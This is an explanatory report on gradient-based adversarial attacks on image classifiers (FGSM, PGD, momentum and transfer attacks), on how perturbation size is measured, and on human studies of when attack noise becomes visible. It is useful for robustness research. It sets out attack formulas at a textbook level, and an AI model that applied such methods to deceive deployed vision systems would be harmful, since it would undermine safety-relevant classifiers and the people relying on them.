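# Visible side effects of gradient-based image attacks and how they distort measurements of robustness

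## How gradient attacks change an image and how the change is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel photographs it had labelled correctly before. Researchers now use such changes to test defences, usually by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered images.

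*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules shared by well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an image from the test data, may change it by up to a fixed amount, and wins if the model's answer differs from the original label. These rules assume that the original label still fits the altered image, which is safe when the change is faint but much less safe when anybody can see it.

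### Labels, losses and gradients

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An 8-bit file stores each number as an integer brightness level from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In this report, d is how many numbers an image has. MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, has grey images 28 pixels square, so d is 784. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072. Many classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, take colour images 224 pixels square, so d is 150,528.

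A neural network passes these numbers through layers of multiplication and addition, using weights that training has set, and ends with one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the label. The loss is a number for how badly this output fits the correct class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the form

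L(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the image and y its true class. A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Raising the loss therefore means pushing the model towards a mistake.

The gradient ∇L shows how to change the image to raise the loss. It has one entry for every colour value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value alone were increased slightly. A negative entry means that decreasing the value raises the loss. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it takes the gradient over the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

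### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With the clipping that later implementations add, it reads

x' = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L)).

The sign function replaces each positive gradient entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The pixel limit ε is the most that any colour value may change. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because no image can be darker than black or brighter than white. The perturbation is the difference between x' and x.

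Take four colour values and a pixel limit of 8/255, which is eight brightness steps. The values and gradients here are invented for illustration.

| Original value | Gradient entry | After adding ±8 | After clipping | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 108 | 108 | +8 |
| 180 | −2.10 | 172 | 172 | −8 |
| 60 | −0.0004 | 52 | 52 | −8 |
| 252 | +0.70 | 260 | 255 | +3 |

The last value was already close to white, so it could rise by only three steps. The second and third values both move by eight steps, although one gradient entry is about five thousand times the other. FGSM applies the full limit everywhere, even where the change hardly affects the model, so a clear sky gets as much noise as a tangle of branches. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) describes the result as a uniform high-frequency noise pattern.

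The attack ignores the size of the gradient because of how the loss responds to small changes. The loss rises by roughly the sum, over all colour values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. If no change may exceed ε, each term is largest when the value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, whatever the gradient's size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this also explains why tiny changes can have such a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise has no such effect on average, since its pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

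For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the limit rather than an approximation to it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one such classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with an ε of 0.25.

### Taking many small steps

A deep network is only roughly linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes a worse guide the further the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the pixel limit and repeat

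x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t)) ).

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255 during training. The earlier "basic iterative method" of Kurakin and colleagues is almost identical but starts from the unaltered image.

Under PGD a colour value can go up on one step and down on the next, so many values may finish short of the limit. Kurakin and colleagues found that the finer perturbations of iterative methods leave the picture intact at higher limits than FGSM's do, and still fool the classifier more often. FGSM is thus weaker and noisier than iterative methods. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn against using FGSM as the only test of a defence and point out that its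 inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks.

### Scoring a model under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly. It depends on the attack used and the limit on how much the attack can change the image, and a stronger attack may lower it.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, but papers count this in different ways. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and only 450 of those are still correct after an attack. The 100 images it first got wrong stay wrong, but 30 of them change from one wrong label to another. Robust accuracy is then 45%, and the error rate over all 1,000 images is 55%. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count only images that the model first labelled correctly, which gives 450 out of 900, or 50%. *Almost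 for Free* (2026) counts every image whose predicted label changes, even if the first label was wrong, which gives 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. The differences are small here but grow when a model has poor accuracy on clean images, as is common among defended models.

The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

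minimise over the weights the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ within the limit ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images it produces. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts this method among the most promising defences and lists lower accuracy as its drawback. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 27% to 64% and clean accuracy of 82% to 94% for defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. It finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy compared with undefended models of the same architecture. The ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for the same test, have robust accuracy of 43.21% to 70.69%.

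Gradient attacks also differ in which model they take the gradient from. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test and computes the perturbation on it. NIST justifies assuming full access by the need to test systems against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and then tries the resulting image on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

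Mądry and colleagues ran both kinds of FGSM attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a limit of 8/255. The attacks added practically the same amount of noise each time, but their effect on accuracy differed. The network scored 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under the white-box attack. It scored 67.0% when the noise came from an independently trained copy and 85.6% when it came from a version of the network trained only on ordinary images.

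### Measuring the perturbation

The amount of change can be measured as an L-infinity size or an L2 size. The L-infinity size of a perturbation is its largest single change, so the pixel limit ε is a cap on L-infinity size. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the four-value example, the L-infinity size is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the L2 size is √(64 + 64 + 64 + 9)/255, or about 0.056.

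Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) comes from engineering, where it serves to judge compressed pictures. It compares the brightest possible value with the average squared change, in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a closer match to the original. On the 0 to 1 scale,

PSNR = 10 · log10( d / (L2 size)² ).

For FGSM all of this collapses into a single number. If clipping does not intervene and no gradient entry is exactly zero, every colour value changes by exactly ε. The sum of the d squared changes is then d·ε², so the L2 size is ε√d. Put that into the formula and d cancels:

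PSNR = 10 · log10( d / (d·ε²) ) = −20 · log10(ε).

| Pixel limit ε | PSNR | L2 size, CIFAR-10 | L2 size, 224-pixel photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48 dB | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 36 dB | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 30 dB | 1.7 | 12 |
| 16/255 | 24 dB | 3.5 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 12 dB | 14 | 97 |

Every doubling of the limit lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB. The rows for 8/255 and 16/255 matter most in practice because most of the defences in the benchmark of Dong and colleagues that were built for a pixel limit used 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. An L2 figure means little without the image size, since the same noise level gives an L2 value seven times as large on the larger photograph, as the L2 columns show.

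Clipping can only shrink a change, so it raises PSNR slightly. For the four example values, PSNR is 31 dB instead of 30 dB. PGD also stays within the limit, so its PSNR can match or exceed FGSM's but cannot fall below −20·log10(ε).

For plain FGSM, PSNR depends almost entirely on ε. It is the same whether the model is robust or fragile, and whether the photograph shows fog or gravel. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, lists PSNR among the usual measures of imperceptibility but notes that computed measures do not always agree with human vision. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, which looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change by pixel measures such as PSNR.

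### The panda and the digits

In the field's best-known example, from the Goodfellow paper, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After FGSM alters the photograph with an ε of 0.007, GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two versions look identical. This ε is in the network's internal units and equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image, which is about 1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, or a PSNR of 48 dB.

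The paper's headline error rates come from a much stronger perturbation. On MNIST, ε was 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. A shallow softmax classifier then misclassified 99.9% of the digits, and a maxout network, a deeper model, misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. With adversarial training, a maxout network's error rate fell to 17.9%. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of images at an ε of 0.1, but that data had been rescaled first, so the 0.1 does not convert directly into brightness steps.

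The average squared change is about four thousand times larger for the MNIST digits than for the panda. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies the larger change by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a change of a quarter of the range leaves dark and light easy to tell apart. It also reports that people read the attacked digits without difficulty. This argument is sound for digits but not for photographs, which have many intermediate pixel values. A reader who remembers the panda and the 99.9% error rate on the digits together will wrongly believe that invisible noise produced both.

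A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret when the noise is strong. Part of it comes from the computed direction of the perturbation, which the attack is meant to test. Part may be damage that the same amount of noise would cause in any direction. In some images, the noise may also have changed the content so much that people would no longer give the original label, in which case the model isn't wrong to give a different one. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, at limits from 2/255 to 128/255. Accuracy halved at the smallest limits, stayed roughly level up to 32/255, and then fell almost to zero at 128/255. They suggest that the later fall happens because such strong noise makes images unrecognisable even to humans. Each of these images lowers the accuracy score as much as a misclassified image that people can still recognise.

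## When attack noise becomes visible to people

FGSM noise is invisible to people at 1/255, the size used on the panda, and obvious at 0.25, the size used on the digits. The point between them where it becomes visible is what experimental psychologists call the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. For an attacked image, this is the smallest change that lets an average observer see that it differs from the original. Eyesight and attention vary, so researchers usually test a group and take the median. The threshold also depends on the picture and on which pixels change, so one photograph has a separate just noticeable difference for each pattern of change.

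*Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) borrows the term "just noticeable difference" for neural networks, where it means the threshold at which a growing perturbation first changes the model's label. This threshold is a property of the model and may be well above or below the point at which a person notices the perturbation.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

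Researchers often call attack noise imperceptible without specifying which of three questions they have in mind.

The just noticeable difference tests whether people can see a change when they have the original to compare with. It is a strict test, since a slightly bluer sky fails it even if nobody would find the picture odd on its own.

A moderator checking uploads has to judge whether an image has been altered without seeing the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing whether people can do this, compares how "modified" people rate attacked images with how they rate untouched images from the same collection. The untouched images serve as a baseline because people also suspect genuine photographs, especially old ones with low resolution and bad lighting. An attack passes if the two average ratings differ by no more than a small tolerance.

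Fazlija and colleagues treat people's ability to name the object as a separate condition, which holds if the most common label people give is the same before and after the attack. Everybody may see heavy grain on a photograph of a dog and still call it a dog. Conversely, a few clean strokes can turn a 3 into an 8 that looks ordinary but no longer fits its label.

As FGSM noise increases, people would probably notice the grain first when comparing the image with the original, then when viewing the image alone, and only later stop recognizing the object. Researchers therefore can't substitute a threshold from one kind of test for a threshold from another.

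### What FGSM noise looks like

FGSM shifts each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, each up or down by ε. If all three go up, the pixel gets lighter, and if all three go down, it gets darker. The other six combinations give it a tint. For example, raising red while lowering green and blue makes the pixel more red. Neighbouring pixels often shift in opposite directions, which produces a fine speckle of light, dark and coloured grain, a little like the noise in a digital photograph taken in poor light.

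The grain is equally strong across the image but easiest to see in smooth areas. Two neighbouring pixels of clear sky may have almost the same colour. At a limit of 8/255, FGSM can raise one by eight brightness steps and lower the other by eight, leaving them about 16 steps apart. Smooth skin shows the grain for the same reason. In fur or foliage, neighbouring pixels may already differ by far more than 16 steps, so the extra difference is hard to see.

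*GreedyFool* (2020) demonstrates texture masking with blocks of three by three pixels, all changed by the same amount. The blocks are easy to spot in a smooth part of the picture and hard to spot in a textured part. *AdvJND* (2020) explains that noise and complex texture both consist of rapid changes from pixel to pixel, so the noise blends into the texture. It also lists luminance masking, in which the brightness of the surroundings affects how well people see a change.

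FGSM noise stands out from the photograph underneath because its pattern is fine, not just because it is strong. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* measures the ratio of pixel-to-pixel contrast to overall brightness in a photograph of peppers. In the clean photograph, most of this contrast is at the edges of objects. FGSM noise at 16/255 spread contrast over the whole picture and raised the ratio to between four and five times its clean value. A smooth wave of the same peak strength, with two broad ripples across the picture in each direction, changed the ratio by less than 1%.

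*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people notice attack noise less when it stays out of uniform regions. The researchers attacked 80 ImageNet photographs with the basic iterative method, and again with a version that changes only regions of complex detail. Both attacks ran until the model was 99% certain of a wrong class. Thirty-five people then looked at pairs of images for five seconds each and answered "Identical" or "Different".

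On average, participants called the image pairs identical less than half the time when the noise covered the whole picture, and more than half the time when it was confined to complex regions. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that people do not perceive the confined noise as a difference, but their participants chose "Identical" significantly less often for these pairs than for pairs that really were identical.

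### Measuring the threshold on a panda, a macaw and a cat

In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked at a few hundred FGSM-attacked images themselves and judged that the noise became visible at about 15/255. They called this a rough estimate that depended heavily on the image and the network. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated 31 pairs of original and attacked images. The average rating stayed below "perceptible difference but not annoying" at noise limits up to 8/255 and came closer to "annoying" at 16/255 and 32/255.

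In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) let each participant find the visibility threshold directly by adjusting the strength of a change to an image. They used three photographs well known in research on attacks (a panda, a macaw and a cat), scaled them to 299 by 299 pixels, and changed each in ten "directions". A direction fixes which colour values change and in what proportion.

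Two of the ten directions were FGSM and PGD noise, computed on Inception v3. In the other eight, each affected value moved towards the middle of the brightness range, by the same number of steps:

- Two directions changed a single red value, either at the centre of the picture or at a random place.
- Four changed 288 values: the red values of 288 scattered pixels, the red values of 288 pixels around the animal's eyes, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, or all three colours of a central patch of 8 by 12 pixels.
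- One changed all colours in a central square 101 pixels wide.
- One changed every value in the picture.

Participants started with the original photograph and pressed one arrow key to strengthen the change or the other to weaken it. They could also return to the original at any time. They submitted the image once it was just noticeably different. In the eight hand-made directions, each press to strengthen the change added one brightness step, up to 128, and anyone who still saw no difference could give up.

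Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did 30 real trials and four attention checks, in which a photograph stayed the same for 19 presses and turned very noisy at the twentieth. The researchers kept only the 42 people who submitted between press 18 and press 22 in all four checks. This strict filter probably favours careful observers, and casual viewers might need stronger noise to notice it.

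The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda at 4/255, half the usual limit of 8/255. The median participant did not notice the 96-pixel patch on the cat until its pixels had changed by 35/255, but Inception v3 already classified the cat as a lynx at 20/255.

A limit of 8/255 therefore allows some visible attacks and excludes some invisible ones. It allows FGSM noise on the panda between 4/255 and 8/255, which a typical participant would notice. It excludes the patch on the cat between 20/255 and 35/255, which fools the model while a typical participant sees no change. Lowering the limit would exclude the visible noise, but it would also exclude more changes that people don't notice.

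### The condition number

Sen and colleagues wanted to know whether any common distance between images could do better. If a distance matched human vision, all just noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size by that distance, whichever pixels they affected. Their condition number measures how far this is from being true:

κ = (largest distance at the visibility threshold) / (smallest distance at the visibility threshold),

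where both the largest and the smallest are taken over the ten directions. A perfect distance would have a κ of 1. Testing more directions could only raise the number, so ten directions give a lower bound.

One of the distances tested is based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. SSIM is 1 for identical images, so the distance is 1 − SSIM.

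| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

These figures use median thresholds and exclude trials in which people gave up. People gave up in 13.2% of all trials and in about half of those with a single changed value. Sen and colleagues also repeated the calculation using the lower quartile instead of the median and treating the thresholds in those trials as infinite. The condition number was still far above 1, ranging from 46 to 163 for L2, from 17 to 24 for L-infinity and from about 16,000 to 256,000 for 1 − SSIM.

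The enormous SSIM figures come largely from the most extreme directions. If only one colour value in the picture changes, nearly all the windows stay the same, so 1 − SSIM is almost zero, and dividing by it gives a huge ratio. The figures therefore don't mean that SSIM is thousands of times worse than L-infinity at judging FGSM noise, which changes the whole picture. The L2 figures have the same problem to a lesser degree.

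Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report thresholds that allow a check without the single-value directions in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, an earlier account of the same experiment. The table gives five of the remaining eight directions for the panda, with L2 sizes calculated from the thresholds on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Change to the panda | Values changed | Median threshold | L2 size at threshold |
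|---|---|---|---|
| Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5/255 | 3.8 |
| All colours of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31/255 | 2.1 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6/255 | 4.1 |
| Whole picture, towards middle brightness | 268,203 | 9.5/255 | 19 |
| FGSM | 268,203 | 4/255 | 8.1 |

Over these five directions, the L2 ratio drops from 143 to about 9. The L-infinity ratio stays at about 14 because it comes from comparing FGSM with the scattered red pixels, not from the single-value directions. Removing the scattered pixels as well leaves only changes to large areas, and the ratios fall to 4.7 for L2 and 2.4 for L-infinity. So for noise that covers much of a picture, the pixel limit is off by a factor of two or three as a measure of visibility, rather than fourteen, which is still a large error when the choice is between 4/255 and 8/255.

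Some of the comparisons are evidence against pixel distances even without calculating a ratio. In the cat image, people noticed a change to 288 red values at 37/255 when the pixels were around the eyes, but only at 62/255 when they were scattered. At equal strength, these two changes have the same size under L2, L-infinity and any other distance that depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes and not on their locations. In the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at 6/255 but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5/255, although the whole picture includes the square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur. With 42 people, both differences are far too large to be due to chance. SSIM has a similar problem, because its values at the point where people notice the change differ clearly between FGSM and the whole-picture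 change, and neither of these is an extreme case.

The experiment is good evidence that these distances do not match what people see, although the exact condition numbers depend on which directions the researchers chose. Similarly, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal found no linear relation between L2 size and what people noticed in attacked photographs of faces (*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*). *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, includes SSIM scores, with a warning that they measure distortion and cannot show that people fail to see it.

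The threshold of 4/255 is harder to generalise because it comes from one photograph of a panda, whose large patches of nearly even black and white make grain easy to see. A picture full of leaves could have a higher threshold. But people also noticed PGD noise on the macaw at an L2 size of 4.1, an average change of about two brightness steps per colour value, which suggests that the panda is not an exception.

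Whether people notice attack noise also depends on the viewing conditions. Participants knew that a change was coming and could return to the original at any time. Each key press replaced one image with the next in the same spot, which probably makes a small difference easier to notice than it would be in two separate pictures.

### Pairs of face photographs

In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) added noise to photographs of people so that an image generator could not learn their faces. They used PGD to compute the noise against a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, rather than a classifier. To test whether the noise was visible, they made 30 pairs of original and altered face photographs at each of three pixel limits. Twenty-six volunteers saw each pair side by side and said which image was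 altered, or that both were the same, giving 780 answers per limit.

| Pixel limit | Error rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.650 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 0.392 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 0.117 | 88.3% |

The 35% score at 4/255 does not establish that noise at that level is invisible. Xu and colleagues attribute the score to chance, since a random pick among three answers is right a third of the time. But "both the same" was never the correct answer, so volunteers who saw no difference would score zero if they chose it and about 50% if they guessed between the two pictures. A mixture of these two habits could produce 35% with nobody seeing the noise. So could volunteers who saw it in a third of the pairs and answered "the same" for the rest. Including a few pairs of identical photographs, as Göpfert and colleagues did, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

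The paper also gives scores based on Thurstone's model, a standard way of turning choices between two items into a scale. These scores follow closely from the same percentages, so they add no separate evidence.

The rise from 35% to 88% is much easier to interpret. People notice the noise more often as the limit goes up, and at 16/255 they find the altered photograph nearly every time. At 8/255 they still find it more often than they would by guessing, which is consistent with Sen and colleagues' conclusion that the usual limit does not guarantee invisible noise. But the two studies don't give a common threshold, because they differ in the attack, the pictures and the way people compared them.

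### Judging an image without the original

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed bird photographs one at a time to 330 people recruited online and asked whether each had been altered. The participants first saw examples of clean and attacked images, including one with a noise limit of 8/255. They almost always missed noise at the lowest limit, 1/255, but flagged most images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

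These rates are surprisingly high for people without the original, probably in part because of the study's design. Each participant saw ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A participant who had already seen the clean version of a bird could compare the noisy one with it from memory. Because four out of five images were altered, a participant who always answered "altered" would also have been right 80% of the time. But participants missed the faintest noise, so always answering "altered" cannot fully explain the rates.

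*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for an attack on models that process both images and text. Participants labelled each of 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They spotted 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255, compared with over 80% at 8/255 in Redgrave and Czajka's survey. Part of this gap may come from the attack, since some attacks produce more visible noise than others at the same ε. The rest may come from the examples and repeated birds in Redgrave and Czajka's survey. Participants in both studies were told to look for noise, and people scrolling past the images would presumably notice less.

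People can often still name the object in an image when the attack noise is visible. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an early experiment in which 349 people looked at handwritten digits after an attack had altered some of the pixels. The altered pixels in such digits are easy to see against the plain background. When no more than about a seventh of the pixels had changed, participants named 90% of the digits correctly, only slightly fewer than with unaltered digits. When more had changed, they named 71% correctly.

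## Why the same pixel limit allows different visible damage

Under a pixel limit of 16/255, no colour value in an image may change by more than 16 brightness steps. The limit doesn't restrict how many values change by that much or what pattern the changes form. Changing one value in a 224×224 photograph by 16 steps gives a PSNR of about 76 dB, and hardly anybody would see it, while changing all 150,528 values by 16 steps gives a PSNR of 24 dB and obvious grain. A results table would list both as attacks at 16/255.

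Real attacks differ less than that, but some still leave much more noise than others at the same limit. Researchers usually compare attacks at one fixed limit, as if that made the images equally noisy.

### How many colour values reach the limit

FGSM changes nearly every colour value by the full limit in one step, while iterative attacks take many small steps. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, uses ten steps of 1.6/255 under a limit of 16/255. A colour value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. With eight steps up and two down, it ends 9.6/255 above its original value, and with five each way it ends unchanged.

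How often a colour value reverses direction depends on the attack. PGD computes a new gradient at each step, and the gradient's sign for a value can flip from one step to the next. Momentum FGSM, a common iterative transfer attack, also uses the earlier gradients. A value that has risen several times therefore tends to keep rising, and more values should end at or near the limit.

PSNR gives a rough idea of how large this difference is. On the 0 to 1 scale, a PSNR of P decibels corresponds to a typical change per colour value of

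10^(−P/20),

where "typical" means the square root of the average squared change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, measured an average PSNR of 28.1 dB for PGD and 24.9 dB for momentum FGSM at 16/255. These figures convert to typical changes of about 10/255 and 15/255. Momentum FGSM comes within a decibel of the 24 dB floor for this limit, and PGD stays about four decibels above it.

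The same figures give an upper bound on the share of values at the limit. Each value at the limit adds ε² to the sum of squared changes, so the share can't exceed the average squared change divided by ε². This bound is about 39% for PGD and 83% for momentum FGSM. The true shares must be lower, because values changed by less than the limit also add to the sum.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the coloured speckle and the ripples along edges in strongly attacked images to values changed by the full amount the limit allows. Dai and colleagues compared momentum FGSM at 16/255 with their own modified version. The modification raised PSNR from 26.9 to 29.5 dB, which means that the typical change fell from 11.5/255 to 8.6/255, while the success rate went from 42.9% to 44.2%. In most of their tests the largest change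 was 16/255 with or without the modification, so reporting only ε would not have shown the improvement. They think that fewer values reached the limit, but they offer this as a plausible explanation and did not measure it.

Their figure for ordinary momentum FGSM also differs by two decibels from that of Zhao and colleagues, although both papers use the same attack name and the same limit. The two groups used different test images and may have used different settings. A reader who knows only the attack and its ε therefore cannot work out how much noise the images contain.

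### The scores of 24 attacks at 16/255

Zhao and colleagues ran PGD and 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, all with a pixel limit of 16/255. They computed the noise on the network ResNet-50 and scored the attacked images in five ways. PSNR compares individual pixels, and SSIM compares small windows of pixels. A third score measures colour difference with a formula from colour science. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the original and the attacked image. FID also uses a network's internal responses, but it compares the full set of attacked images with the full set of originals.

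The table gives the scores for PGD and four of the transfer attacks. DI is an early attack that varies the size of the image while computing the noise. RFA computes its noise on an adversarially trained model. CDA is a generative attack, in which a trained network produces the noise. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for the other three scores.

| Attack at 16/255 | Typical change | PSNR | SSIM | Colour difference | LPIPS | FID |
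|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0/255 | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 |
| DI | 10.2/255 | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 |
| Momentum FGSM | 14.6/255 | 24.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 48 |
| RFA | 15.1/255 | 24.5 dB | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60 |
| CDA | 15.7/255 | 24.2 dB | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

PGD had the best result on four of the five scores. The exception was SSIM, on which two versions of RFA beat it.

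Visible damage depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. RFA's typical change, for example, is 1.5 times the size of PGD's, and its PSNR is among the worst of all the attacks tested, yet its SSIM is the best. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to RFA's mostly smooth changes, which leave the structure of the picture largely intact. Momentum FGSM changes the colour values by about as much as RFA does, but its SSIM of 0.576 is the third lowest.

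DI and PGD are almost identical on four scores, but DI's FID is twice as high. FID uses features from the Inception network, and an attack that transfers well to Inception models disturbs such features whether or not people can see the noise. A high FID may therefore partly reflect a successful attack. CDA's very high FID probably has another cause. Zhao and colleagues point out that generative attacks add much the same pattern to every image, which shifts the whole set in one direction. Almost all of the CDA images received the same wrong label, "harp".

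The patterns differ enough for a computer to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the attack used on an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among the 24 attacks. It identified the generative attacks without error.

Ten graduate students who knew the field also compared attacked images in pairs, saying which had the higher visual quality or that the two were similar. The 3,000 pairs covered every combination of the attacked versions of each of ten photographs, including pairs from the same attack. The students rated the generative attacks lowest, in line with most of the computed scores. But they compared attacked images only with one another, so their answers rank the attacks without showing which ones people would notice beside the original. Ten photographs is also a small sample when visibility depends so much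 on the picture.

### Which attacks people pick out

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares four attacks on models that process images and text. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, all with a pixel limit of 16/255. They had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack at 16/255 | Share of its images selected |
|---|---|
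| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

The researchers told participants that exactly half of the 40 images were perturbed, when all of them were. Because everyone had to pick 20, the four percentages average 50% no matter how visible the noise was, so they are not ordinary detection rates. Even a participant who saw noise in every image would have left half of them unselected.

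Participants selected AnyAttack's images far more often than M-Attack's, although both attacks had the same pixel limit. The two-point gap between M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 is much smaller than the variation in the results, so it doesn't show which of them is easier to see.

In the separate test of M-Attack-V2 described in the previous section, people could label each image freely. They wrongly flagged 2% of the clean images at 16/255 and 6.9% at 8/255, so the evidence that they could see the noise at 8/255 is weaker than the detection rate of 27.4% suggests. Their detection rate at 16/255 was 42%, higher than the 32% in the four-way comparison, probably because each person there used about 14 of their 20 picks on the more obvious AnyAttack and SSA-CWA images, which left about six for the other 20 images.

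The four-way comparison used only a pixel limit of 16/255, so it is unclear whether people would see equally large differences between these attacks at 8/255, where all the noise is fainter.

### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer attacks sacrifice invisibility to fool more models. Several generative attacks fit this conclusion because they were both the most successful and the most visible. DI fits it less well because it fooled DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, on 99% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD, while its images were practically as clean as PGD's on every score except FID.

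A fixed limit also makes it hard to tell why one attack beats another. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of more than a hundred attacks, with 16/255 as the standard limit. With noise computed on ResNet-50, the basic iterative method fooled that network on 99.6% of images and FGSM on only 49.2%. On VGG-16, a different network, FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5%. They attribute the iterative method's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that its noise suits ResNet-50 too closely. But FGSM also puts more noise into the image at the same limit, which could explain why it transfers better, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

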